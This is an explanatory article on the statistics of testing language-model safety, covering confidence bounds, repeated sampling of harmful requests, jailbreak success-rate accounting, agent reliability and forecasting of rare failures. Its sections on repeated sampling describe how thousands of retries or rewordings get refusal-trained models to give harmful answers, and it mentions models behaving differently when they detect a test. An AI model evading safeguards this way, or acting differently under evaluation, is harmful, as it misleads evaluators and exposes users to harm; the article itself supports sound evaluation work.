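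Kaur's audit compares only the sizes of the suites. Kaur took the number of prompts from each suite and applied the same assumed failure rates to all of them. The suites measure different things. Kaur's figure of 250 for XSTest, the smallest, counts its safe prompts, which measure how often a model refuses needlessly. SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges these differences but defends the comparison, arguing that people cite all eight to support similar claims about deployment.

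### What counts as one trial

The calculations so far treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

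Here $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts within a family. The prompts are unrelated if $\rho$ is 0, but if it is 1, each family passes or fails as a whole, and 520 prompts in 52 families give only as much information as 52 unrelated prompts. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the information a test gives. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 unrelated ones. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the equivalent number falls to about 153.

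These effective sizes are approximations, and Kaur advises against putting them into the Clopper-Pearson formula. A beta-binomial model accounts for the dependence directly by giving each family its own failure probability. For 52 families of ten prompts with a correlation of 0.1, it raises the upper bound after a clean result from 0.57% to about 0.82%. Applying the rule of three to 274 prompts would give 1.1%, which overcorrects. Both methods raise the bound because correlated failures make a clean result more likely at any given average failure rate. Both also require knowing how the prompts are grouped, and none of the nine developer disclosures that Kaur reviewed included this.

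Outputs are even more dependent when an expert attacks a model adaptively, choosing each message based on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. One such trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, a tester who began at even odds should lower her probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

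If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the probability only to 40%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make an attack a good test. The tester also has to know how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. Kaur suggests measuring the success rate against unsafe models on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If the tested model behaves differently when it detects a test, that measurement will overestimate the attack's chance of success against it.

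### The limits of testing alone

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants reached similar conclusions in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is about 1.14 million years for one copy of the system, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side.

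They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults that developers have already found and fixed. For six experimental programs, one such model predicted that the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the reliability target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Fixing faults makes the remaining ones harder to find, so extrapolation didn't remove the need for long testing.

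Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of prediction. Consider an observer who begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. The same holds almost exactly for counted outputs. After 1,000 clean outputs, this observer should assign a probability of about 50% to the next 1,000 all being clean, and about 0.1% to the next million all being clean. A claim that every future output will be clean is therefore very unlikely to be true once deployment is much larger than the test.

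Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But they show that an observer's confidence after the test has to come mostly from her prior belief. In one of their examples, she can conclude after 1,000 hours without a failure that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours only if she gave it a 46% chance before the test began.

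Unlike flight software, a language model can be tested by running many copies at once, so the limit is the number of outputs a tester can pay for and judge, and rarely time. Looking back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made far larger simulated tests possible. They warned that doubts about the test equipment, and about the method for deciding whether each result is correct, then become more important than the sample size. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on what other evidence is available.

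### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian tester can use that other evidence too, but she has to state it as a probability. A full prior distribution is hard to justify, and when the test finds no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to it. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the system meets its design goal", and then draws the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would give.

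Their example is the claim that a self-driving car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do, about one per 92 million miles. Without prior evidence, 95% confidence in this claim requires a test of 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% sure the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million, more than with no prior at all, because the method includes her doubts explicitly and uses the worst case consistent with them.

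For small rates, the number of clean trials needed is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\big(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

where $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most the design goal $\varepsilon$, and $p$ is the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence. For a language model, let the claim be a failure rate of at most 0.1% and the goal 0.001%. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, about 750 clean outputs are enough, a quarter of the 2,995 that the classical calculation requires. With 50% the number is about 2,970, practically no saving, and with 10% it is about 5,200.

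So only someone with strong grounds for confidence before the test gets this saving. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning parts. A good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has met its target ten times out of ten and nothing else is known, the chance that the next product meets it is 11/12, or 92%. Their calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

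In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini add that good development practice is mainly evidence that software contains no faults at all, not that its failure rate is below some figure. This argument applies poorly to language models. The usual sampling rule gives every token a nonzero probability at any temperature above zero, so a harmful response is always possible, however unlikely, unless the software removes unlikely tokens or blocks the response.

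If an assessor using the conservative method starts with only the belief about the design goal, no amount of testing without failures can justify a claim stricter than that goal. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that which prior is most pessimistic depends on the claim. The worst-case prior for "the rate is below 0.1%" differs from the one for "the next million outputs will all be safe", and an assessor who uses one in place of the other may be too optimistic.

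*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who thinks test results may not be independent because failures may come in clusters. If her initial confidence in the system is too low, more tests without failures eventually make her less confident. In some scenarios, a record without failures supports less confidence than a record with a few. A long run without failures fits a reliable system, but it also fits an unreliable one whose failures come in bursts that the test happened to miss. Isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

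### From the tested prompts to other prompts

The bounds above apply only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on every request in Welsh and on nothing else. A test in which one prompt in a million is Welsh will almost certainly find no failures, but the model will fail on nearly every request in a service for Welsh speakers. Kaur uses a general version of this example to show that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another. To draw a conclusion about the second distribution, the tester needs a linking assumption, which is a stated connection between the two distributions.

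One possible link between the test and use is a limit on how much the mix of prompts differs between them. If no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 2.9%. Such a limit is hard to establish in practice. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

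An assessor who can't guarantee a link between tested and untested cases can give it a probability. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, which is enough to support a claim of human-level safety there. The car is about to move to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the first city required.

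Further driving in the first city helps at first, but in the 80% case a very long clean record eventually increases the mileage needed in the second city. The record makes it more plausible that the first city is exceptionally safe for this car, and the assessor's remaining doubt is that the second city may be different. A benchmark with a million clean prompts has the same weakness if nobody can say how its prompts relate to those of real users.

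Evidence from actual use avoids this problem, because the prompts come from users. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which starts with a small deployment to limit the harm from early failures. As the system operates safely, the conservative estimate of its future reliability rises, and the operator can justify a larger deployment.

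## Experiments that sample the same prompt many times

A model's average failure rate over a stream of requests is little guide to its failure rate on any one of them. A tester has to send the same request repeatedly to learn how often the model fails on it.

### The design

The tester fixes the prompt, the model and its settings, draws $k$ responses and has a judge label each one. After doing this for every prompt on a list, she can compare the at-least-one rate with the one-response rate, which is the average failure probability of the prompts and which she estimates from the pooled rate. For $m$ prompts with failure probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$, the expected values are

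$$\text{one-response} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i \qquad\qquad \text{at-least-one} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

Only the at-least-one rate depends on $k$, the number of responses drawn per prompt. If a model fails on a prompt in 1 of 1,000 responses on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.1% in one draw, 9.5% in 100 draws and 63% in 1,000.

A tester who has already drawn $n$ responses to a prompt, $f$ of them failures, doesn't need a new experiment for each smaller $k$. She can calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ responses would contain a failure:

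$$1-\binom{n-f}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ responses from $n$. A prompt with one failure in 10,000 responses counts fully towards the at-least-one rate for $k=10{,}000$, but only as 0.01 of a prompt for $k=100$. The formula gives the rate for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, but not for larger $k$.

### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues sent the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. They drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, more than three million per model. A small language model trained as a judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a failure. For comparison, they also drew one response to each request at temperature 0.

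| Model | Requests with a failure, one response | Requests with a failure, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, this is an increase from about five requests to about 230. One of this model's responses to a request for help with a fake passport was a plain refusal, while another listed general steps "for educational purposes".

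The two columns differ in temperature as well as the number of responses, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. But at temperature 1, the share of requests with a failure also rose steadily as the number of responses grew.

Llama-3.1-8B initially produced failures on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 responses per request. An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A fails 20% of the time on ten of 100 prompts and never on the others. Model B fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt. With one response per prompt, A's failure rate is 2% and B's is 0.1%. With repeated sampling, the share of prompts on which A fails at least once can never exceed 10%, while B's share passes 10% after about 105 responses per prompt and reaches 63% after 1,000. Model B is therefore safer for people who ask once but less safe than A against people who keep trying.

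Even 10,000 responses without a failure don't establish that a request is safe, because by the rule of three its failure probability could still be as high as three in 10,000. The judge's false alarms also matter more with this many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 responses to a request that never fails. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is a possible source of error. They also tested only small models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, so their percentages don't apply to current commercial systems.

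### Why the spread across prompts matters

Suppose half the prompts on a list never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time. The pooled failure rate is 10%. If every prompt failed at that rate, the at-least-one rate over ten responses would be $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65.1%. The actual rate is half of $1-0.8^{10}$, or 44.6%. It is lower because repeated draws can't produce a failure on the safe prompts, and a second failure on the same prompt doesn't raise the at-least-one rate.

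For a given pooled rate, the at-least-one rate is highest when all prompts are equally likely to fail. It is lowest when some prompts always fail and the rest never do, in which case it equals the pooled rate however many responses the tester draws. These limits can be far apart. In the AIRBench experiment by Broadwater and Broadwater, 7.5% of responses failed. If every prompt had failed at that rate, practically all prompts would have had at least one failure in 150 responses, but only 27% did.

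The spread also affects how a tester should divide her budget between new prompts and repeated responses. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error in an average. With $M$ prompts and $N$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated one-response rate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

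where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the failure probability across prompts, and $E[p(1-p)]$ averages the randomness of single responses. More responses per prompt shrink only the second term.

If half of a large population of prompts never fail and half fail 20% of the time, 1,000 responses to 1,000 different prompts estimate the average failure rate with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts give a standard error of 1.3 points, and more responses to the same 100 prompts can't bring it below one point. A tester who wants only the average therefore does better with new prompts. To measure an at-least-one rate, she has to repeat prompts, because one response per prompt can't distinguish this population from one in which every prompt fails 10% of the time. These standard errors assume that the prompts are independent draws from the wider population. Milletarì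 and Kundu warn that repetition can't correct an unrepresentative choice of prompts.

### The comparison of 89% with 31%

Huang and colleagues compared a method that scored 89% with one that scored 31%. For the first, they sampled 392 responses to each prompt, eight at each of 49 sampling settings. For the second, they produced 500 versions of each prompt but judged only one response to the last version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count a prompt as a success for the second method if at least one of 392 versions succeeded.

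Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable, but their best-of-392 figure combined the effect of changing the settings with the effect of trying many times. The replication by Chouldechova and colleagues could separate the two effects because it used 49 responses at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the one-response rate stayed near 20% at most settings while the at-least-one rate rose.

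The limits described above explain how this is possible. At a temperature close to zero, a prompt tends to fail either nearly every time or hardly ever, so if the average failure rate is 20%, the at-least-one rate is also close to 20%. If every prompt failed 20% of the time, the at-least-one rate over 49 responses would be almost 100%. Raising the temperature moved the model part of the way from the first situation towards the second. On the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, though, the one-response rate also rose more clearly with temperature.

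Sending an unaltered prompt many times can work nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaking methods, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of about 50 attempts worked, but their baseline for unaltered prompts used a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at temperature 2, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best method reached 88% on Llama 2, and most stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the prompts were also harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Still, a jailbreaking method given 50 attempts should at least outperform the unaltered prompt given 50 attempts.

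The order of the steps also matters when an attack has several variants. Suppose one variant succeeds on half the prompts and another on the other half. The success rate is 100% if the tester may choose the better variant for each prompt, but 50% if she has to choose one variant for all prompts. Papers on jailbreaking have used "Top-1" for both figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't make the calculation clear. A reader can rarely convert one figure into the other unless the experimenters kept the verdict on every response.

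### Three responses against one hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a short and a long test of the same 90 AIRBench prompts. Four models answered each prompt at temperature zero, three times in the short test and 100 times in the long one. In the short test, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had nearly equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the long test, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's were failures.

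Broadwater concludes that short tests can hide differences in reliability. Short tests can miss rare failures on single prompts, but that doesn't explain these averages, because the expected share of failures is the same with three responses per prompt as with 100. Under the study's own scoring rule, the labels from the long test correspond to scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Chance is unlikely to produce such large gaps in a short test of 270 responses per model, so the two tests probably differed in something besides length, such as how the judge scored them. More repetition should, however, reduce the share of prompts without a recorded failure, and that share fell for all four models.

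The comparison between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of Gemma's failures were responses that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent text. If every type of failure counts, Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS. If only harmful content counts, the rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, a ratio of 4.2. If unclear refusals count but incoherent text doesn't, the ratio is 11.

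Broadwater found that estimates of the average settled after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. A tester looking for rare failures needs far more, because a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses would be absent from a sample of 50 about 95% of the time.

### Success on every run

Benchmarks for agents often use the reverse measure, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If success means a safe run, the all-runs rate is one minus the at-least-one failure rate. But in most of these benchmarks, a run fails if the agent doesn't complete the task correctly, and many such mistakes are harmless.

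For a given average success rate, the all-runs rate is higher when success rates vary across tasks. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is still 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 58% of tasks.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or granting an employee access to an application. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The agents talked to a simulated user and worked with a database, which the software reset before every run so that one attempt couldn't affect another. Automated checks looked for wrong, missing or unwanted changes.

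Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-run success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 had rates of 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between the models was nine points for a single run and 30 points for all 20. If every task had been equally hard for Opus 5, it would have had a 0.03% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Instead, its failures all fell on about half the tasks, while Kimi-K3's fell on more than four fifths of them. A company that can restrict an agent to tasks it has passed repeatedly would therefore gain more from Opus 5 than would be expected from the single-run rates.

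*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. By this classification, the model Qwen3.8-27B always solved about 11% of tasks, sometimes solved 78% and never solved 11% in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Its single-run success rate was 51.7%, but an agent that always solved about half the tasks and never solved the rest would have a similar rate.

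*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a smaller benchmark of analytical tasks, includes results close to that second pattern. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was the same for all three attempts as for at least one, so it solved each task either every time or never. On another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as succeeding or failing in the same way on repeated attempts at one task. An agent that makes the same dangerous mistake every time is consistent in this sense, so a consistency score needs to be reported with a success rate.

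All-runs rates are also hard to estimate from a few runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates that an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials has a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs consists entirely of successes. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8% instead. The counting method is correct on average over many tests, but any single estimate is very unstable when the group size $k$ is close to the number of runs. Seven successes would give 0%, nine would give 20%, and ten would give 100%. Eight successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability from 44% to 97%. The chance of eight successes in a row could therefore be as low as 0.2% or as high as 82%, so 2.2% is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy the agent.

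### Whether anyone would try 10,000 times

One objection to the experiment by Angell and colleagues is that no ordinary user sends the same request 10,000 times. For someone who asks once or twice, the one-response rate describes the risk better.

Angell and colleagues point to the scale of deployment. If users send a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the model will produce one such response a day on average. This average depends only on the one-response rate and the number of requests. The at-least-one rate matters when the first failure does most of the damage, as when one person obtains working instructions for a weapon and can pass them on. In that case it makes little difference whether one person asks 10,000 times or 10,000 people ask once each.

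Different users will rarely use the same words, however, and the wording can matter more than the repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to defeat the tested models' safety training. They then estimated the failure probabilities by reweighting responses from a deliberately unsafe version of each tested model. One request to Llama-3.1-8B, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated failure probability of about one in eight million. For one of its rewordings, the estimate was 28%. This was the most harmful of the 25, so it isn't typical. But users rephrase a refused request a few times far more often than they repeat it thousands of times. Ten thousand draws from one wording can therefore greatly underestimate the risk from many people with the same aim, or overestimate it if that wording happens to be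 unusually likely to cause a failure.

A determined person can automate the retries. Broadwater illustrates testing costs with an example in which 11,250 responses, including a verdict on each, cost about 95 cents. The person also has to find the harmful response among thousands of refusals, but software can do much of this. When Chouldechova and colleagues had a separate scoring model choose the response for the judge, the at-least-one rate fell only modestly. Checking whether technical instructions work is harder than recognising a refusal, so the search would be harder for someone without the expertise to do it.

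A company that runs a model as a service can limit repeated requests, close accounts and filter responses. Angell and colleagues tested the models without these protections, so their figures don't measure what a persistent user could get from a protected service. They are more relevant to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run privately and query as often as they like.

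## Estimating the worst case from a small test

Repeated sampling shows how often a model fails on the prompts in a test. A developer who expects millions of other prompts also wants to know how often the model will fail on the worst one, which is probably not in the test.

### Why a maximum needs its sample size

Suppose a model fails half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and practically never on the rest. A tester who draws 100 prompts at random has a 9.5% chance of including a bad one, so she will usually report a highest failure probability of about zero. If she draws 10,000 prompts from the same stream, she will almost certainly report 50% for the same model.

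If a share $s$ of prompts has a failure probability above some level, the chance that the highest of $n$ random prompts lies above that level is

$$P(\text{highest} > \text{level}) = 1-(1-s)^n$$

When $s$ is $1/n$, this probability is about 63%. The maximum over $n$ prompts therefore tends to lie near the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which Jones and colleagues call $Q(n)$. For 100 prompts this is the 99th percentile, and for a million it is the 99.9999th. A reader who doesn't know $n$ can't tell which percentile a published maximum estimates.

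The highest level among $n$ test prompts is a noisy estimate of the worst case. It exceeds the level expected from a test ten times as large about one time in ten, and falls below the level expected from a test a third as large about one time in twenty.

### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast $Q(n)$ for a large deployment from a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then use the forecast to estimate three risks. Their forecast of the worst-query risk, the highest failure probability among $n$ prompts, is $Q(n)$ itself. They estimate the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, as $1/n$ for the $n$ at which $Q(n)$ equals the threshold. They estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response, by simulating a deployment, with ordinary failure probabilities drawn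 from the test data and the rare, higher ones from the forecast.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, extend it to a share of $1/n$, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

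If the fitted line is $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative, the forecast score for $n$ prompts is

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The conversion in step 2 is needed because a probability can't exceed 1, while scores and rising straight lines have no upper limit. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of such maxima approaches one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of values above a level falls along a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with how regularly language models improve as developers use more computation to train them. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it right.

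If we write the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds as $10^{-x}$, a straight line in the scores means that every tenfold increase in $n$ divides $x$ by the same number. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). Then $x$ falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in $n$ divides $x$ by 1.5.

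| One prompt in | $x$ | Failure probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A tester who found no failure probability above 0.01% in 1,000 prompts should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about 1.7% of the time. Extending the logarithms of the probabilities directly would have given 100%. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the data. If the second probability had been half as large, the forecast would have been 0.6%, and if it had been twice as large, 3.9%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast depend less on any one of them, but the highest few still strongly influence the slope.

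### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used these prompts to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing a harmful fact. This requires a single pass through the model, so it cost less than sampling responses. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they then forecast the highest such probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

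They compared the line with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, giving ordinary prompts as much influence as extreme ones. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, mean error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
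| Behaviour frequency, mean error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts, mean error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A mean error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The line also produced fewer underestimates, which matter most for safety because they give a developer false confidence.

Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth, as did 72% of forecasts of worst-query risk in the experiment with fixed sentences. It is unclear from the wording whether the 72% covers every test size or only the larger ones. (It is a different figure from the baseline's 72% share of underestimates.) If it covers the same forecasts as the mean error of 1.7, the remaining 28% missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these misses may concern probabilities too small to matter,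 since the average error was below two percentage points.

Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the mean error for worst-query risk from about 2.0 to about 1.3, while the baseline hardly improved. The ten highest scores are the top tenth of 100 prompts, which is barely a tail, but the top hundredth of 1,000.

The probability of one fixed sentence doesn't count other wordings of the same harmful fact. So in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. They forecast the highest failure probability in sets of up to 10,000 prompts with a mean error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. In the cases where no test prompt failed more than half the time but some later prompt did, the forecast correctly predicted this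 75% of the time. These results are much better than those for fixed sentences, but the probabilities were also much larger and the extrapolation shorter.

They also applied the method to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. The mean error was 0.06 for the line and 0.12 for the baseline. When they averaged over ten questions at a time, the two methods were about equally accurate.

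Forecasts can also be judged by the decisions they lead to. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

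### When the line bends or a kind of prompt is missing

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic". They counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was lower than the highest value in the larger set. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of more than 60.

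They trace the errors to three causes, one of which is chance. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as the level that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, but the true share might be one in 500 or one in 5,000. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the top score is rarer than the method assumes, so the forecast tends to be too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

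Curvature can also make the forecast wrong, because the straight line is only an approximation. The forecast will be too low if scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

The third cause is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test, which always lowers the forecast. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores come from other kinds of prompt, and a line through them may contain no information about the rare kind.

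Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecasting method can solve this problem if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They instead train the model so that the line fits its highest scores better. In two artificial tasks, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with hidden traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14, and also reduced the worst-case risk. The method helps only developers who are willing to change the model, and it needs training examples of the rare kinds of prompt.

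### Measuring rare failures with a substitute model

Fitting the line requires a failure probability for each test prompt, and measuring that directly takes many responses if failures are rare. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They draw responses from a substitute model that fails more often, then reweight the failures to correct for the change of model.

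Suppose a particular harmful response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the real model and one in ten under the substitute. Each time it appears, it should count as only a thousandth of a failure. In 500 draws from the substitute it appears about 50 times, which gives an estimate of $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000. For $k$ responses $x_1$ to $x_k$ from the substitute, the estimator is

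$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{substitute}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls the response a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the substitute can produce every response that the real model can.

The estimate's precision depends on the choice of substitute model. A substitute that rarely fails gives little advantage over sampling the real model directly. The estimate is also imprecise if the substitute fails constantly but in ways the real model almost never would, because most of the failures then have negligible weights and a few have very large ones. Angell and colleagues make their substitutes by adjusting the real model's internal activity as it generates text, and use a tenth of the requests to find the version that should give the steadiest estimates.

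They compared 1,000 reweighted responses per request with 10,000 direct ones, using the same 313 requests and five models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. The two estimates agreed closely for most requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, two failures that harmless questions can provoke, and it reduced the number of samples needed most for the rarer of the two.

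This comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct responses contained no failure, so estimates far below one in 10,000, including the one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B, have no direct check. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a model available only as a service.

Failures that take several forms cause a further problem. Suppose nine tenths of a model's failures are of a kind that the substitute hardly ever produces. The tester will usually see only the other kinds and report a tenth of the true rate. Very occasionally she will see a failure of the first kind, give it an enormous weight, and report a rate far too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but almost none is close to the true rate.

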